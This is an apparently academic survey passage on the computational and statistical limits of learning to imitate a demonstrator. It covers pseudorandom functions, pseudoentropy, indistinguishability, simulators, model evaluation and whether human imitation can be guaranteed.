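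To see where s/(ε²δ) comes from, suppose the learner has a full description of Bob except for a 1,000-bit secret, and predicts with an exact mixture over all possible secrets. Its total excess loss is then at most 1,000 bits. By Pinsker's inequality, each prediction that is more than 0.1 away from Bob's distribution adds at least 0.029 bits to the expected excess loss, so on average there are at most about 35,000 such rounds, however long Bob talks. If the learner picks a round at random from the first 350,000, the chance that it picks such a round is at most 10%.

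If Bob's algorithm is unknown, the number of observations also has to account for its description and for errors in the extrapolator. For s = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.1, the formula s/(ε²δ) gives one million observations, times a constant that the paper leaves unspecified. Someone who sends 100 messages a day would take 27 years to send a million. The formal theorem replaces s with s + n, where n is the length of one observation, or with s + d if the learner has an upper bound d on the length of the rest of Bob's description. Leaving out the constants, the efficient Eve of 2006 needs a billion observations in the same example. Naor and Rothblum prove a lower bound of order s/ε + 1/δ, which is about 10,000 here, so the true requirement could be much smaller than a million.

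Hirahara and Nanashima show that a learner can stop at a random round, without using its knowledge of Bob to decide when. This works because Bob can surprise the predictor only a limited number of times, and he doesn't know which round the learner will choose. Naor and Rothblum had argued that the learner must use that knowledge, because Bob could wait until any fixed round to start using his secret, but their argument only rules out stopping at a fixed round.

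This guarantee covers most rounds, but not all. If Bob uses his secret only once, in a round he chooses, Eve will probably predict that round wrongly. The lower bound of 1/δ comes from such a Bob. In each round he says 0, unless his secret is among the first fifth of the secrets that his earlier messages haven't ruled out, in which case he says 1 and reveals it. Alice always knows what he will say. Eve can only guess 0, and she is wrong with probability 0.2, which is too often if δ = 0.1. This remains true until he says 1, and in about one case in nine he still hasn't after ten rounds. In Valiant's model, a learner can make its chance of failure tiny with little extra work by repeating the learning and testing the results, but Eve can't do this because Bob's sequence of rounds happens only once.

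### What the learner's running time depends on

The extrapolator works on almost all the strings that the universal machine prints, but it may fail on Bob's record. By domination, a string that is rare under Qₜ can be up to 2 to the power cd times more common in Bob's messages. The learner could guard against this by using an inverter that fails with probability well below 2 to the power −cd, but the inverter's running time grows with the reciprocal of its failure probability. With a 1,000-bit secret, this would take at least as long as trying every secret.

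The solution is to treat the secret as part of the randomness rather than part of the program. A short program can choose a random secret and run Bob with it. Averaged over all secrets, Bob's records are distributed like this program's output, so the penalty depends only on the length of the code. The secret's 1,000 bits still increase the number of observations needed, but not the exponent in the running time. However, the guarantee now covers almost all secrets that an efficient process would choose, not every possible secret.

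Hirahara and Nanashima use a quantity called computational depth to identify the secrets for which the learner is fast. Let K(x) be the Kolmogorov complexity of x, which is the length of the shortest program that prints x when there is no time limit. The depth of x for time t is

−log₂ Qₜ(x) − K(x).

The depth of a string x is roughly the number of bits we could save in describing x if we had unlimited time to unpack the description. A random 1,000-bit key has almost no depth, since its shortest description is the key itself, which a program can print immediately. The output of a pseudorandom generator is also shallow, because its short description (the code and the seed) unpacks quickly. A string is deep if a short program can print it after an enormous computation, but no similarly short program can print it quickly.

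Efficient samplers almost never output deep strings. The probability that a sampler running for t steps outputs a string of depth greater than k is at most 2⁻ᵏ × t, up to a constant factor that depends on the sampler. For t = 2³⁰ (about a billion steps) and k = 50, the bound is about one in a million, ignoring the constant factor.

Hirahara and Nanashima prove that the extrapolator can fail only on deep strings. If it fails on x, then x belongs to a set with very low probability under Qₜ. Someone with unlimited time could compute the whole set and specify x within it using fewer bits than a quick description would need. This gap between the slow and quick descriptions makes x deep. The learner's running time grows as a power of 2^d, where d is the depth of Bob's initial secret, and it is polynomial for almost all efficiently chosen secrets.

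The learner would still be far from practical. It has to invert computations at least as long as everything Bob has done, and the constant that depends on the length of his code could be huge, as the paper concedes. Even if one-way functions didn't exist, it is unknown whether any polynomial-time learner could handle every secret, including the deep ones. Such a learner would break auxiliary-input one-way functions, a weaker cryptographic tool that only has to be hard to invert for some publicly known settings, not for typical ones. Standard proof techniques can't show that if one-way functions didn't exist, auxiliary-input ones wouldn't either.

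### Other learning tasks

An extrapolator is useful for more than imitation, because with enough samples of what comes next, you can estimate the probability of each outcome, list the most likely outcomes or choose the best response to them. These tasks can have different answers. For example, the most likely reply from the person who accepts 60% of invitations is always yes, but an imitator would say yes only 60% of the time.

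Hirahara and Nanashima prove that if efficient algorithms exist for typical instances of any one of four such tasks, they exist for all four, and that this happens exactly when one-way functions don't exist. The first task is to learn fixed distributions, and the second is to learn changing ones such as Bob's. The third is agnostic learning, in which the learner must predict labels almost as well as the best rule in some class, even if no rule fits them perfectly. The fourth looks much easier, because the learner may ask for the label of any input, is tested on uniformly random inputs, and only has to do slightly better than guessing.

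Xiao's theorem that learning to generate is as hard as learning to classify depends on the same kind of inversion. In the terms of his title, to appreciate music is to predict which pieces Alice will like, and to create it is to produce new pieces in Beethoven's style. Suppose an efficient algorithm can learn to generate from every distribution that a small circuit can sample. It could then distinguish pseudorandom functions from random ones, so no small circuit would be hard to invert, even in the auxiliary-input sense. To learn Alice's taste, we give the algorithm pieces labelled with her verdicts, and it returns a circuit that generates new pieces with verdicts. Given a new piece, we use the inverter several times to find random bits that make the circuit output that piece, and predict the verdict that the circuit most often attaches to it.

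This argument covers every target that a small circuit can sample, whereas Hirahara and Nanashima's results concern typical ones. However, it starts from a much stronger assumption, that the learner never fails on any such target. It also requires that an efficient process produce the examples. Xiao constructed an artificial setting in which all algorithms can use a special oracle. There, learning to generate is easy, but learning to classify is hard when no efficient process can produce the examples. Most known proof techniques would still work in the presence of any oracle, so they can't remove this requirement. Xiao believes the restriction is reasonable because efficient computation can simulate any physical process that supplies the examples.

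### Finding the parameters, and quantum sources

The universal learner outputs a program that imitates the source, but it doesn't identify which member of a known family the source is. A learner is proper if it must name a member of the family that is close to the source, for instance by giving a key, and improper if it may output any program. Proper learning is at least as hard, because anyone who has the right key can imitate the source. In the hidden-coin example, a learner could generate new samples without finding the hidden parameter r, so it's natural to expect proper learning to be strictly harder.

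Hiroka and colleagues prove that proper learning is hard on average for some efficiently samplable family if and only if one-way functions exist. Hirahara and Nanashima had already proved the same equivalence for improper learning, but their technique doesn't directly extend to proper learning. The new part is that if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient learner can find a distribution from the family that is close to the target, provided that an efficient process chose the target. Together, the two equivalences show that there is no average-case gap between proper and improper learning in general, but particular families can still have one, so the results are consistent with the hidden-coin example.

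These results concern sources that an ordinary computer can simulate. If a source needs a quantum computer, its output may be hard to learn even without one-way functions. For quantum sources, Hiroka and colleagues replace one-way functions with one-way puzzles. A quantum algorithm produces a puzzle together with an answer, and no efficient quantum algorithm given only the puzzle can find an answer that passes a check. The check may take unlimited time. One-way puzzles might exist even if one-way functions don't, and they exist if and only if proper learning of quantum-samplable distributions is hard on average.

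Learning distributions is the right counterpart to these puzzles because checking an answer is slow in both cases. Someone who has learned a rule for labelling inputs can test it on fresh examples, but there is no general efficient way to test whether a proposed distribution matches a source. The hardness of learning quantum labelling rules therefore probably can't characterise the puzzles.

If the learner must instead come as close as possible, in KL divergence, to a target outside its family, the task is hard for quantum learners if and only if PP ≠ BQP. This condition means that quantum computers can't efficiently solve every problem that asks whether more than half of a computation's possible random choices lead to the answer yes. It is a safer assumption than the existence of one-way puzzles, which implies it. It is still unknown whether proper and improper learning are equally hard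 for quantum sources, because the classical proof builds its hard family from pseudorandom functions, and nobody knows how to construct those from one-way puzzles.

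## How close is close, and who judges

An imitator can be close to a person in total variation distance, in excess log loss, or in the sense that no efficient test can tell the two apart. The last sense uses a judge, an algorithm that reads a text and accepts or rejects it. The judge's advantage is the difference between how often it accepts the person's texts and how often it accepts the imitator's. Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient judge has a negligible advantage.

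If judges may take unlimited time, the largest possible advantage is exactly the total variation distance. The best judge accepts the strings that the person is more likely to produce than the imitator is. By Pinsker's inequality, a small excess log loss guarantees a small total variation distance, which in turn limits the advantage of every judge. But the distance can be small even when the excess log loss is large, and it can be large even when every time-limited judge has only a small advantage.

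Closeness also depends on how much text we compare. Suppose an imitator matches a person exactly, except that one message in a hundred is something the person would never write. For a single message, the total variation distance is 0.01 and the excess loss is −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.0145 bits. Over 100 independent messages, the excess loss adds up to 1.45 bits and the distance grows to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. The distance can't grow more than this, by a bound for repeated samples stated in *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025). An imitator that is 99% accurate per message is therefore easy to catch in a long correspondence.

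### Two imitators of the keyed pairs

The three measures give different results for the distributions D_k, which output a random 128-bit input x followed by the value f_k(x) of a pseudorandom function. An imitator that outputs 256 random bits is at total variation distance 1 − 2⁻¹²⁸ from D_k, and a code built from it uses 128 extra bits per pair, but no efficient judge without the key can tell its output from real samples.

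Another imitator picks its own key k′ and outputs pairs from D_k′. Its excess loss is infinite because it gives probability zero to almost every correct pair, so by this measure it is worse than noise. But it is a better imitation to a judge who knows nothing about k. Any key could be the person's, so the imitator's pairs look exactly like hers, even to a judge with unlimited time. Such a judge could tell the noise from her pairs, because almost certainly no key fits two pairs of noise.

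### What the judge knows

A friend who shares k can catch either imitator from a single pair by computing f_k(x) and comparing it with the second half of the text. The person always passes this test, while the noise passes with probability 2⁻¹²⁸.

Whether it matters that only the friend can tell depends on how the text is used. If it goes to an efficient program that doesn't contain the key, such as a spam filter or a program that writes replies, every outcome will be almost equally likely with the real text and the imitation. Otherwise, running the program and checking for an outcome that was noticeably more frequent with the real text would be an efficient test that separates the two, which indistinguishability rules out. But if the 128-bit values are one-time codes that a bank checks with its own copy of k, the imitator's codes will all fail.

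The difference also matters if the person's later behaviour depends on the key. Suppose she publishes k at the end of the year, so that anyone can recompute the earlier values. The noise imitator can't produce a key that fits its record. The imitator that chose k′ can publish k′ and pass if it wrote the whole record. If it took over in June, it would need k itself, just as the imitator in the sealed-bid example needed the original bid. So an imitator that passes every efficient test until December may still fail when the key is due to be published.

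A judge can also have a secret that the source never uses. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) describes pseudorandom generators with a trapdoor, a secret that lets its holder distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings with an advantage above 0.99. The generator runs on a fresh seed each time and doesn't need the trapdoor. An imitator that outputs random strings would fool any efficient judge without the trapdoor, but not one who has it.

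The judge's information also affects training. A generative adversarial network trains a generator against a second network, the discriminator, which tries to tell generated samples from real ones. On the keyed pairs, this training can't improve on noise, because no efficient discriminator without the key can tell noise from real samples. For the Ising models of Risteski and Vuong, by contrast, an efficient discriminator that has the training data can reject the output of any efficient learner.

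### Randomness that only looks like randomness

Håstad and colleagues introduced pseudoentropy to measure how random a source looks to efficient judges. A source has pseudoentropy of at least h bits if there is a source with at least h bits of true entropy that no efficient judge can tell apart from it. If a pseudorandom generator stretches a 128-bit seed to a million bits, its output has at most 128 bits of entropy but a million bits of pseudoentropy.

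The definition also applies to the single symbol that a next-symbol predictor must predict after a given text. Suppose a source answers random questions with yes or no, and a pseudorandom function with a secret 128-bit key determines each answer, with 90% of them yes. After a thousand answers, almost certainly only one key fits, so the next answer is determined and its true entropy is practically zero. But an efficient judge can't distinguish it from a coin toss that gives yes with probability 0.9, so its pseudoentropy is 0.469 bits.

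Vadhan and Zheng (2012), in *Characterizing pseudoentropy and simplifying pseudorandom generator constructions*, proved that this surplus of apparent randomness is equivalent to difficulty of imitation. Let X be the text so far, B the next symbol, drawn from an alphabet of at most polynomial size, and H(B | X) the true entropy of B given X. Then B has pseudoentropy of at least H(B | X) + δ if and only if no efficient algorithm can sample a next symbol from a distribution whose KL divergence from the true one is at most δ. In the example, the surplus is 0.469 bits, which is also the excess loss of an imitator that outputs yes 90% of the time. No efficient imitator can do noticeably better.

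We can prove one direction by using log loss as the judge. Suppose no efficient judge can tell the real symbol B from a symbol C that has δ more bits of entropy given X. Then any efficient predictor must have nearly the same average loss on B as on C, since otherwise its loss could be used to tell them apart. Mixing a little uniform noise into the predictor prevents extreme losses. The predictor's average loss on C is at least C's entropy, H(B | X) + δ, so its average loss on B is at least about that much, and its excess loss is at least about δ.

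For the other direction, Vadhan and Zheng show how to turn a judge into a predictor. If B lacks the surplus, then for every symbol C with δ more bits of entropy, some efficient judge can tell B from C. A theorem from game theory then gives a single judge D, a mixture of efficient ones, that works against every such C. The predictor gives each symbol b a probability proportional to 2 to the power κD(X, b), so symbols that the judge considers real get more weight. We choose κ so that the predictor's own entropy is H(B | X) + δ. The KL divergence from the truth to this predictor then equals

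δ − κ × (advantage of D against the predictor),

which is less than δ. The predictor is efficient, so B was not hard to imitate.

An efficient observer therefore cannot, in general, split a predictor's remaining loss into true randomness and structure that takes too much computation to find. Suppose a predictor has an average loss of L bits and no efficient predictor does noticeably better. Some of this loss may be due to structure that only a slow algorithm could find. But by the theorem, no efficient observer can tell the source from another whose true entropy is about L, where even a slow algorithm could not noticeably reduce the loss. For example, an efficient observer cannot tell whether a loss of 0.469 bits on the yes-or-no answers comes from a source that uses a secret key or one that tosses a coin.

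Finding a better predictor proves that part of the old loss was structure, but no number of failed attempts to find one proves that the rest is noise, unless we know from elsewhere how the source works. The same difficulty arises with losses other than log loss. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) includes a version of the theorem, due to Zheng, for a family of entropy measures and their corresponding losses.

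### Whole texts and single symbols

The theorem holds in this form only for small alphabets. For example, let f be a one-way permutation, X a random output of f, and B the whole input that produced it. No efficient algorithm can sample B given X, but B has practically no pseudoentropy, because anyone can check a proposed input by applying f. Vadhan and Zheng give another version for long strings, in which the judges and predictors are circuits of polynomial size. It replaces sampling with computing weights proportional to the probabilities. This is easy for B, since the weight is 1 if f(B) = X and almost zero otherwise.

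The order of a text also affects how random it looks to a judge who reads it bit by bit. Haitner, Reingold and Vadhan introduced next-bit pseudoentropy to measure this, adding up the apparent randomness of each bit given the true bits before it. If a generator's million-bit output is followed by its 128-bit seed, the next-bit pseudoentropy is at least a million bits. The pseudoentropy of the whole text is only 128 bits, because a judge with the complete text can run the generator on the seed and compare. If the seed comes first, the next-bit pseudoentropy is also 128 bits. So a judge who checks a predictor one symbol at a time, always given the true symbols before it, may accept predictions that are a million bits worse than the best possible ones.

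### Far apart but indistinguishable

The keyed pairs show that distributions can be far apart even when no efficient judge can distinguish them. Goldreich (1990), in *A Note on Computational Indistinguishability*, proved that such pairs of efficiently samplable distributions exist if and only if pseudorandom generators exist, and therefore if and only if one-way functions exist.

One direction is immediate, because a generator's output and the uniform distribution are such a pair. For the other, suppose P and Q are efficiently samplable and indistinguishable, with total variation distance 0.1. If we draw 2,000 samples from each, the distance between the batches' distributions is at least 0.9999, but efficient judges still can't tell the batches apart. We toss a coin and write 0 followed by a batch from P, or 1 followed by a batch from Q. The batch almost always determines the first bit. If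 we replace that bit with a fresh coin toss, no efficient judge can detect the change, but the entropy rises by almost one bit. The original string therefore has more pseudoentropy than entropy, and we can build a generator by hashing many independent samples of it.

The requirement that P and Q be efficiently samplable is essential. Without it, Goldreich notes, a counting argument proves that such pairs exist without any assumption. There are so few efficient judges, compared with the number of possible distributions, that some distribution concentrated on a tiny fraction of all strings is one that no efficient judge can tell from uniform.

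If one-way functions didn't exist, an efficient judge could separate any two efficiently samplable distributions that differ noticeably (at least at infinitely many text lengths). An imitator that passed every efficient test would then be close in total variation too.

### Simulators for a fixed set of judges

So far the judges could use any polynomial amount of time. If we fix a limit on their time in advance, some imitator always satisfies them, however complicated the source is. *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, 2009) proves this for all judges up to a given size s.

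For a source that answers questions, let g(x) be the probability of yes to question x. We start with a simulator that says yes half the time to everything. If some judge in a fixed set can tell its answers from the real ones with an advantage above ε, that judge must tend to favour questions where the simulator's probability is too low, or ones where it is too high. We adjust the simulator's probabilities by ε times the judge's output, in the direction that reduces the discrepancy. Each adjustment lowers the average squared error by at least ε², and the error starts at no more than 1, so the process ends after at most 1/ε² steps. With ε = 0.01, the final simulator combines at most 10,000 judges. It may still be wrong about most individual questions, but no judge in the set can tell its answers from the real ones with an advantage above ε.

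For distributions over strings, the size of the simulator also depends on how concentrated the source is. If no string is more than 2ᵏ times as probable as under the uniform distribution, there is a simulator of size s times a polynomial in 1/ε and 2ᵏ that is no more concentrated than the source. For a random x followed by a one-bit answer, k is 1. For the keyed pairs, k is 128, which makes the bound useless. Trevisan and colleagues point out that if the simulator is allowed to be more concentrated than the source, it can simply replay a recording of enough real samples. The recording has to be somewhat larger than the judges, so that they can't contain enough of it to recognise it.

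These theorems prove that a simulator exists but don't give a way to learn one from samples. Each step of the construction requires finding a judge that can distinguish the current simulator from the true distribution. If the judges are a list of a thousand tests, a learner can run every test on the samples and carry out the whole process. If they are all circuits of size s, there are exponentially many candidates. In the yes-or-no example, when s is large enough, one of these circuits contains the key and can distinguish the true answers from those of a simulator that says yes with probability 0.9 on every input. The process would add this circuit to the simulator, which would then contain the key too. But finding the circuit from samples would give the learner a way to predict the answers, which the pseudorandomness of the function rules out.

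*Defensive Generation* (2026) gives an efficient learning procedure for the more favourable case, where the collection of tests is fixed in advance. As data arrive one at a time, the procedure finds a generative model that these tests can't refute. Some earlier methods had to check the tests one by one, which is impossible for very large collections.

The simulators of Trevisan and colleagues are larger than their judges. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes the same contrast for pseudorandom generators. A cryptographic generator has to pass tests that run much longer than it does, while a generator in complexity theory may use more time than its judges. Trevisan and colleagues also prove that a simulator can't in general be smaller than its judges, because for every size s there is a rule for which a judge only slightly larger than s catches every simulator of size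 s with a large advantage.

Dwork and Tankala get around this limit by fixing the rule first and then choosing s to suit it. For every yes-or-no rule on n-bit inputs, they prove that there is a size s and a simulator of that size against which no judge of size up to s¹⁰⁰ has an advantage above 0.1. They enlarge the simulator whenever such a judge exceeds that advantage. Each enlargement reduces the remaining error by a fixed amount, so only a limited number are possible. The size s is always polynomial in n, but the exponent can be as large as 10³⁰⁰. The proof again shows only that the simulator exists. Also, a judge with an advantage of 0.1 per answer can soon detect a simulator that has to answer many questions.

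### Ranking models with a test set

Even with unlimited computing time, we can't always measure how close a model is to the true distribution from a finite test set. In *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) asked whether we can at least determine which of two models is closer, given enough held-out samples.

We can't reliably judge from samples how close a model is to the true distribution in KL divergence. Suppose two models agree about a common string, but one gives a rare string A a probability of one in a billion and another string B practically none, while the other model does the reverse. One of the two is exactly right. A test set of a million samples has only about a one in a thousand chance of containing A or B, so it almost never shows which model is right. Yet the KL divergence of the wrong model can be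 as large as we like, depending on how close to zero its smaller probability is.

This example relies on extreme losses, which we can prevent. If we mix 1% uniform noise into a model of 256-bit strings, its loss never exceeds about 263 bits, and its average loss rises by at most 0.0145 bits. A few hundred thousand samples are enough to estimate its average loss to within a bit. Since the source's entropy is the same for both models, comparing their losses also compares their KL divergences, although the divergences themselves remain unknown.

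Total variation distance is bounded, but models are hard to rank by it. Aiyer and colleagues show that, given two models, a test set can identify one whose distance from the true distribution is at most about three times the other's, and that no method can guarantee a smaller factor. They also show that log loss can rank models wrongly by this measure. For example, a model that is perfect except that it writes gibberish 10% of the time has a total variation distance of 0.1 but an excess loss of only 0.152 bits per text. Log loss therefore ranks it above the model from the first section that wrongly rules out a single one-in-a-billion string, whose excess loss is infinite. Yet a reader would notice the gibberish after about ten texts and would almost never notice the other model's error.

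Precise estimates are possible if we limit the set of judges, each of which is a yes-or-no test. Aiyer and colleagues measure the richness of such a set by its VC dimension, the largest number of strings that the judges can sort into accepted and rejected in every possible way. If the VC dimension is finite, a large enough number of samples gives an accurate estimate of every judge's advantage at once. The judges that can be described in a million bits have a VC dimension of at most a million, so a few hundred million samples would be enough for an accuracy of 0.1, up to a constant factor. But finding the judge with the largest advantage could require trying up to 2 to the power of a million of them. On the keyed pairs, anyone who could find it efficiently would break the pseudorandom function.

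### Errors that no training can remove

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, relate a model's closeness to the truth to the rate at which it produces false statements. They divide the plausible strings into valid ones and errors, and assume that the training data contain only valid ones. The model can then serve as a classifier, which considers a string valid if its probability exceeds 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Let V be the number of valid strings and m the classifier's rate of mistakes on an equal mixture of real samples and random errors. They prove that

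error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − c,

where c measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the strings it considers valid and the true probability of those strings.

Sometimes m is large because the data don't contain the answer. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect the model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. Kalai and colleagues also discuss errors on questions whose answers are too hard to compute, such as when someone asks a model to decrypt a message.

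The keyed pairs are another such example, since the data determine the key but no efficient learner can find it. If an efficient learner outputs a model whose probabilities are quick to compute, then m is about 1/2, because otherwise the model could be used to distinguish values of f_k from random strings. V/E is about 2⁻¹²⁸, so the error rate is at least about 1 − c. A model that outputs noise classifies no string as valid, so c is zero and almost all its pairs are wrong. A model that replays stored pairs makes no errors, but c is almost 1 because those pairs have almost no probability under D_k.

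## What the barrier implies for a guarantee of near-exact imitation

Suppose a polynomial-time learning algorithm has the following guarantee. After observing a polynomial number of any person's utterances, it outputs, with high probability, a predictor whose distribution for the next utterance is within a small total variation distance of the person's own.

The hardness theorems suggest a short argument against a guarantee of near-exact imitation. If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom functions. A person is an efficient sampler with a secret state, and so is a demonstrator who answers every question x with f_k(x), where f_k is a pseudorandom function with secret key k. If the guarantee assumes only that the demonstrator is efficient, it must cover this one too. But after any polynomial number of answers, a polynomial-time learner can't predict the answer to a new question, and its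 distribution is almost as far from the true one as possible. Therefore no polynomial-time learner can be guaranteed to imitate a person.

The argument refutes a guarantee that covers every efficient demonstrator. It applies to human demonstrators only under several further assumptions, most of which are open to reasonable objections.

### Whether one-way functions exist

An efficient learner that could imitate every efficient demonstrator would break every pseudorandom function, so anyone who claims to have such a learner is claiming to have broken most of modern cryptography. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so a defender of the guarantee could deny that they do, but we can test the guarantee without settling that question. AES, a standard cipher, uses a secret key to turn one 128-bit block into another, and cryptographers treat it as pseudorandom. We could give the learner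 a million random blocks with their encryptions and ask it to encrypt one more. If it can't, the guarantee is false for demonstrators of this size.

The guarantee would not follow even if one-way functions did not exist. Hirahara and Nanashima's universal learner would then imitate demonstrators whose secrets came from an efficient process, with rare exceptions, but nobody knows how to extend this to every possible secret.

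### Whether a person is an efficient sampler with a secret

Naor and Rothblum introduce their model with the robot from the film *Terminator 2*, which can impersonate anyone it touches, so they clearly meant the model to cover people. It fits them fairly well, because it puts almost no limits on the demonstrator's memory or on how the demonstrator's behaviour may change.

The brain may do something that no efficient algorithm can simulate. There might then be no efficient imitator to find, and the guarantee would have to cover an even larger class. A defender of the guarantee therefore needs the assumption that the brain can be simulated efficiently more than a critic does.

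The secret state raises a more serious difficulty. Everyone has memories that others can't see, but this alone doesn't make a person hard to imitate. If someone accepts 73% of invitations, an observer can estimate that hidden rate by counting. A secret makes imitation hard only if observers can't work back to it from the behaviour it shapes, as with the key of a pseudorandom function. The argument shows that some members of the class covered by the guarantee have such a secret, but not that any person does.

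### What the learner already knows

A learner that imitates people doesn't need to assume that its demonstrator could be any efficient process. It can start out knowing the language, the typical opinions of people with a given background, and the behaviour of a million other individuals.

Prior knowledge about the secret reduces the data the learner needs. Naor and Rothblum note that their upper bounds depend on the secret's entropy, given what the learner knows at the start, and not on its length. Suppose a person's secret state takes 1,000 bits to describe, but 900 of them are the same for everyone. The remaining entropy is at most 100 bits, and the bound on the number of rounds falls by a factor of ten.

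Training on many people may not reduce the computing time needed to learn to imitate the next one. Suppose everyone in a population answers questions with the same pseudorandom function, each using an independent 128-bit key. A learner trained on a million of these people could work out the general pattern, and we could even give it the function's code. Without the next person's key, it still couldn't feasibly predict her new answers better than by guessing. If people instead differed only in the biases of a thousand coins, the same training would make the next person easy to learn.

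So the argument must assume that people differ in some way that no efficient algorithm can estimate from behaviour, even after the learner has accounted for everything people have in common. No theorem about all efficient demonstrators can establish this, because it is an assumption about human beings in particular.

### A lifetime of speech

The learner has only a limited amount of behaviour to learn from, so it might fail because it has too little data rather than too little computing time.

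A person who speaks 15,000 words a day for 60 years, in ten-word utterances, produces about 33 million utterances. Hirahara and Nanashima's bound for a secret of s bits is on the order of s/(ε²δ) observations, where ε is the permitted total variation distance and δ the permitted chance of failure. Ignoring the constant factor, ε = δ = 0.1 gives 1,000 observations per bit, so a lifetime of speech is enough for a secret of 33,000 bits, or about two printed pages of plain text. For closer imitation, with ε = δ = 0.01, the bound is a million observations per bit. The same lifetime is then enough for a secret of only 33 bits, about the length needed to give every living person a different number.

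Treating each word as a separate observation would multiply the sample size by ten, but an error of 0.1 per word is a much looser target because the errors add up over an utterance.

The number of observations required may be lower, since s/(ε²δ) is only an upper bound. Naor and Rothblum's lower bound is of order s/ε + 1/δ, or about ten observations per bit when ε = 0.1. At that rate, a lifetime of observations is enough to learn a secret of at most about 3.3 million bits, roughly the text of a short novel. Some demonstrators with larger secrets can't be learned in a lifetime, even with unlimited computing time. People plausibly remember more than a novel's worth of things that their listeners don't know. But the bound describes the worst demonstrators, and a learner doesn't need to learn a memory that never affects what someone says.

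Both bounds include only what the person knew when the learning began, so anything she experiences privately afterwards counts as chance. An imitator can therefore meet this standard without knowing about those later experiences.

A learner can have enough data to imitate a speaker and still lack the computing time to do it. For a 128-bit key, the formula with ε = δ = 0.1 gives a sample size of 128,000 utterances, which our speaker produces in about 85 days. If each utterance is an answer f_k(x), the learner then has the information it needs but no feasible way to extract it. Recording the rest of the speaker's lifetime could help only if the new recordings showed a different kind of thing, such as the intermediate steps of the person's reasoning.

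### Which kind of closeness

The argument measures closeness by total variation distance, under which random strings are almost as far as possible from the answers f_k(x). But no efficient judge without the key can tell them apart, so the defender could offer a weaker guarantee that no efficient judge who lacks the person's secrets will notice the difference.

This weaker guarantee holds for the demonstrator who answers with f_k(x), but it also fails for some efficient demonstrators. One example is a demonstrator who publishes a verification key and then signs randomly chosen messages. An imitator that takes over from her would have to forge signatures, and anyone with her public record can detect the failure. Signature schemes can be built from one-way functions, so the weaker guarantee is false under the same assumption as the stronger one.

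Weakening the guarantee to indistinguishability therefore helps only with demonstrators whose outputs reveal no publicly checkable evidence of their secrets. For these demonstrators, indistinguishability may be all a user wants, depending on who will read the imitation.

### One fixed person

The hardness theorem fixes the learner before drawing the key, so it does not rule out a polynomial-time program that imitates a particular person. If an efficient program can simulate that person's brain, then that program, with the person's current state written into it, imitates them perfectly.

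"Polynomial time" also has no meaning for a single person of fixed size, so a claim about Anna has to include a specific number of steps, such as the 2¹²⁸ needed to try every 128-bit key.

But knowing that a good program exists is little help in finding it. Someone selling an imitation of Anna needs a reason to believe that their method found a good program for her. The theorem rules out one reason, that the method works for every efficient demonstrator, but leaves others, such as evidence from other people. If the method passes a set of tests on 1,000 randomly chosen people without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it would fail those tests for fewer than 0.3% of the population. Anna is probably not one of the exceptions, unless we have a special reason to think she is.

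This evidence covers only differences that the tests can detect. In the imaginary population where everyone has their own key, an imitator that outputs random answers would pass every efficient test on all 1,000 people if the testers didn't have the keys, even though its distribution would be wrong for every person. So a record of successful tests supports the claim that judges like the ones who ran them can't tell the imitator from the person, but it can't support a claim about total variation distance without some independent reason to think that people have no such keys.

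The point that a good program exists for Anna assumes that the program starts from her actual state. A next-symbol predictor has to continue from her public record instead. If she has just published f(x) for a one-way permutation f, an efficient predictor can't tell what x she will reveal, even if everyone knows exactly how Anna works. So even without a family of possible people, a single fixed person can be impossible to predict efficiently, though she is easy to simulate from a copy of her state.

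### Restricting the class to what nature can sample

One response to the argument is that hardness theorems allow sources that nature would never produce. *Samplability makes learning easier* (presented at a 2026 conference) shows that restricting the sources in this kind of way can make learning much easier, though for a related problem and not for imitation itself.

Valiant's model for learning yes-or-no rules requires success for every distribution of inputs, including those that no efficient process could generate. The paper studies what changes when an efficient process must generate the inputs. Its first theorem gives a class of rules that takes exponentially many examples to learn in Valiant's model, but only polynomially many examples and polynomial time under this restriction.

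The construction uses a large set of strings that is "evasive", meaning that a small circuit can output a limited number of members it has stored but almost never hits any others. The class contains every rule that answers no outside the set, whatever it answers inside. If the inputs were spread evenly over the set, each new input's label would be unrelated to the earlier ones, and a learner would have to see nearly all the labels. An efficient process can't produce such inputs, because the members it outputs are almost always among the few it has stored. A learner therefore succeeds by memorising the labels it has seen and answering no to everything else.

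The set of correctly signed messages for a given verification key is not evasive, even though forging signatures is hard. A set is evasive only if no small circuit can easily produce new members, and a small circuit with the signing key built in can easily produce new signed messages.

The first theorem relies on rules that no small circuit can compute. For rules that small circuits can compute, the paper proves a similar separation in computing time, assuming that one-way functions exist and a conjecture that some evasive set has an efficient membership test. The conjecture would imply P ≠ NP, so a proof is probably far off, but the paper shows that it holds in a setting where every algorithm has access to the same random function. Another theorem shows that for some classes, polynomially many examples are enough if the inputs come from circuits of size s, but exponentially many are needed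 if the circuits may be larger by a factor of about n log s.

The questions a person answers are usually chosen by other people, who are efficient too. Under the samplability restriction, an imitator therefore doesn't need to correctly answer questions that nobody could ever ask. But the restriction doesn't make it easier to imitate the demonstrator who answers with f_k(x), because uniformly random questions are easy to generate and their answers are already hard to predict. The paper describes samplability as a baseline that real distributions satisfy rather than a description of them, and suggests looking for further structure. Arguing that people are easy to imitate would require finding such structure in people.

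### Asking the person when in doubt

In 2016, Jessica Taylor and colleagues listed robust human imitation as an open problem in aligning advanced machine-learning systems with human interests. Several theorems now guarantee that an imitator will come close to its demonstrator. None contradicts the hardness results, because each either allows unlimited computation or restricts the class of demonstrators.

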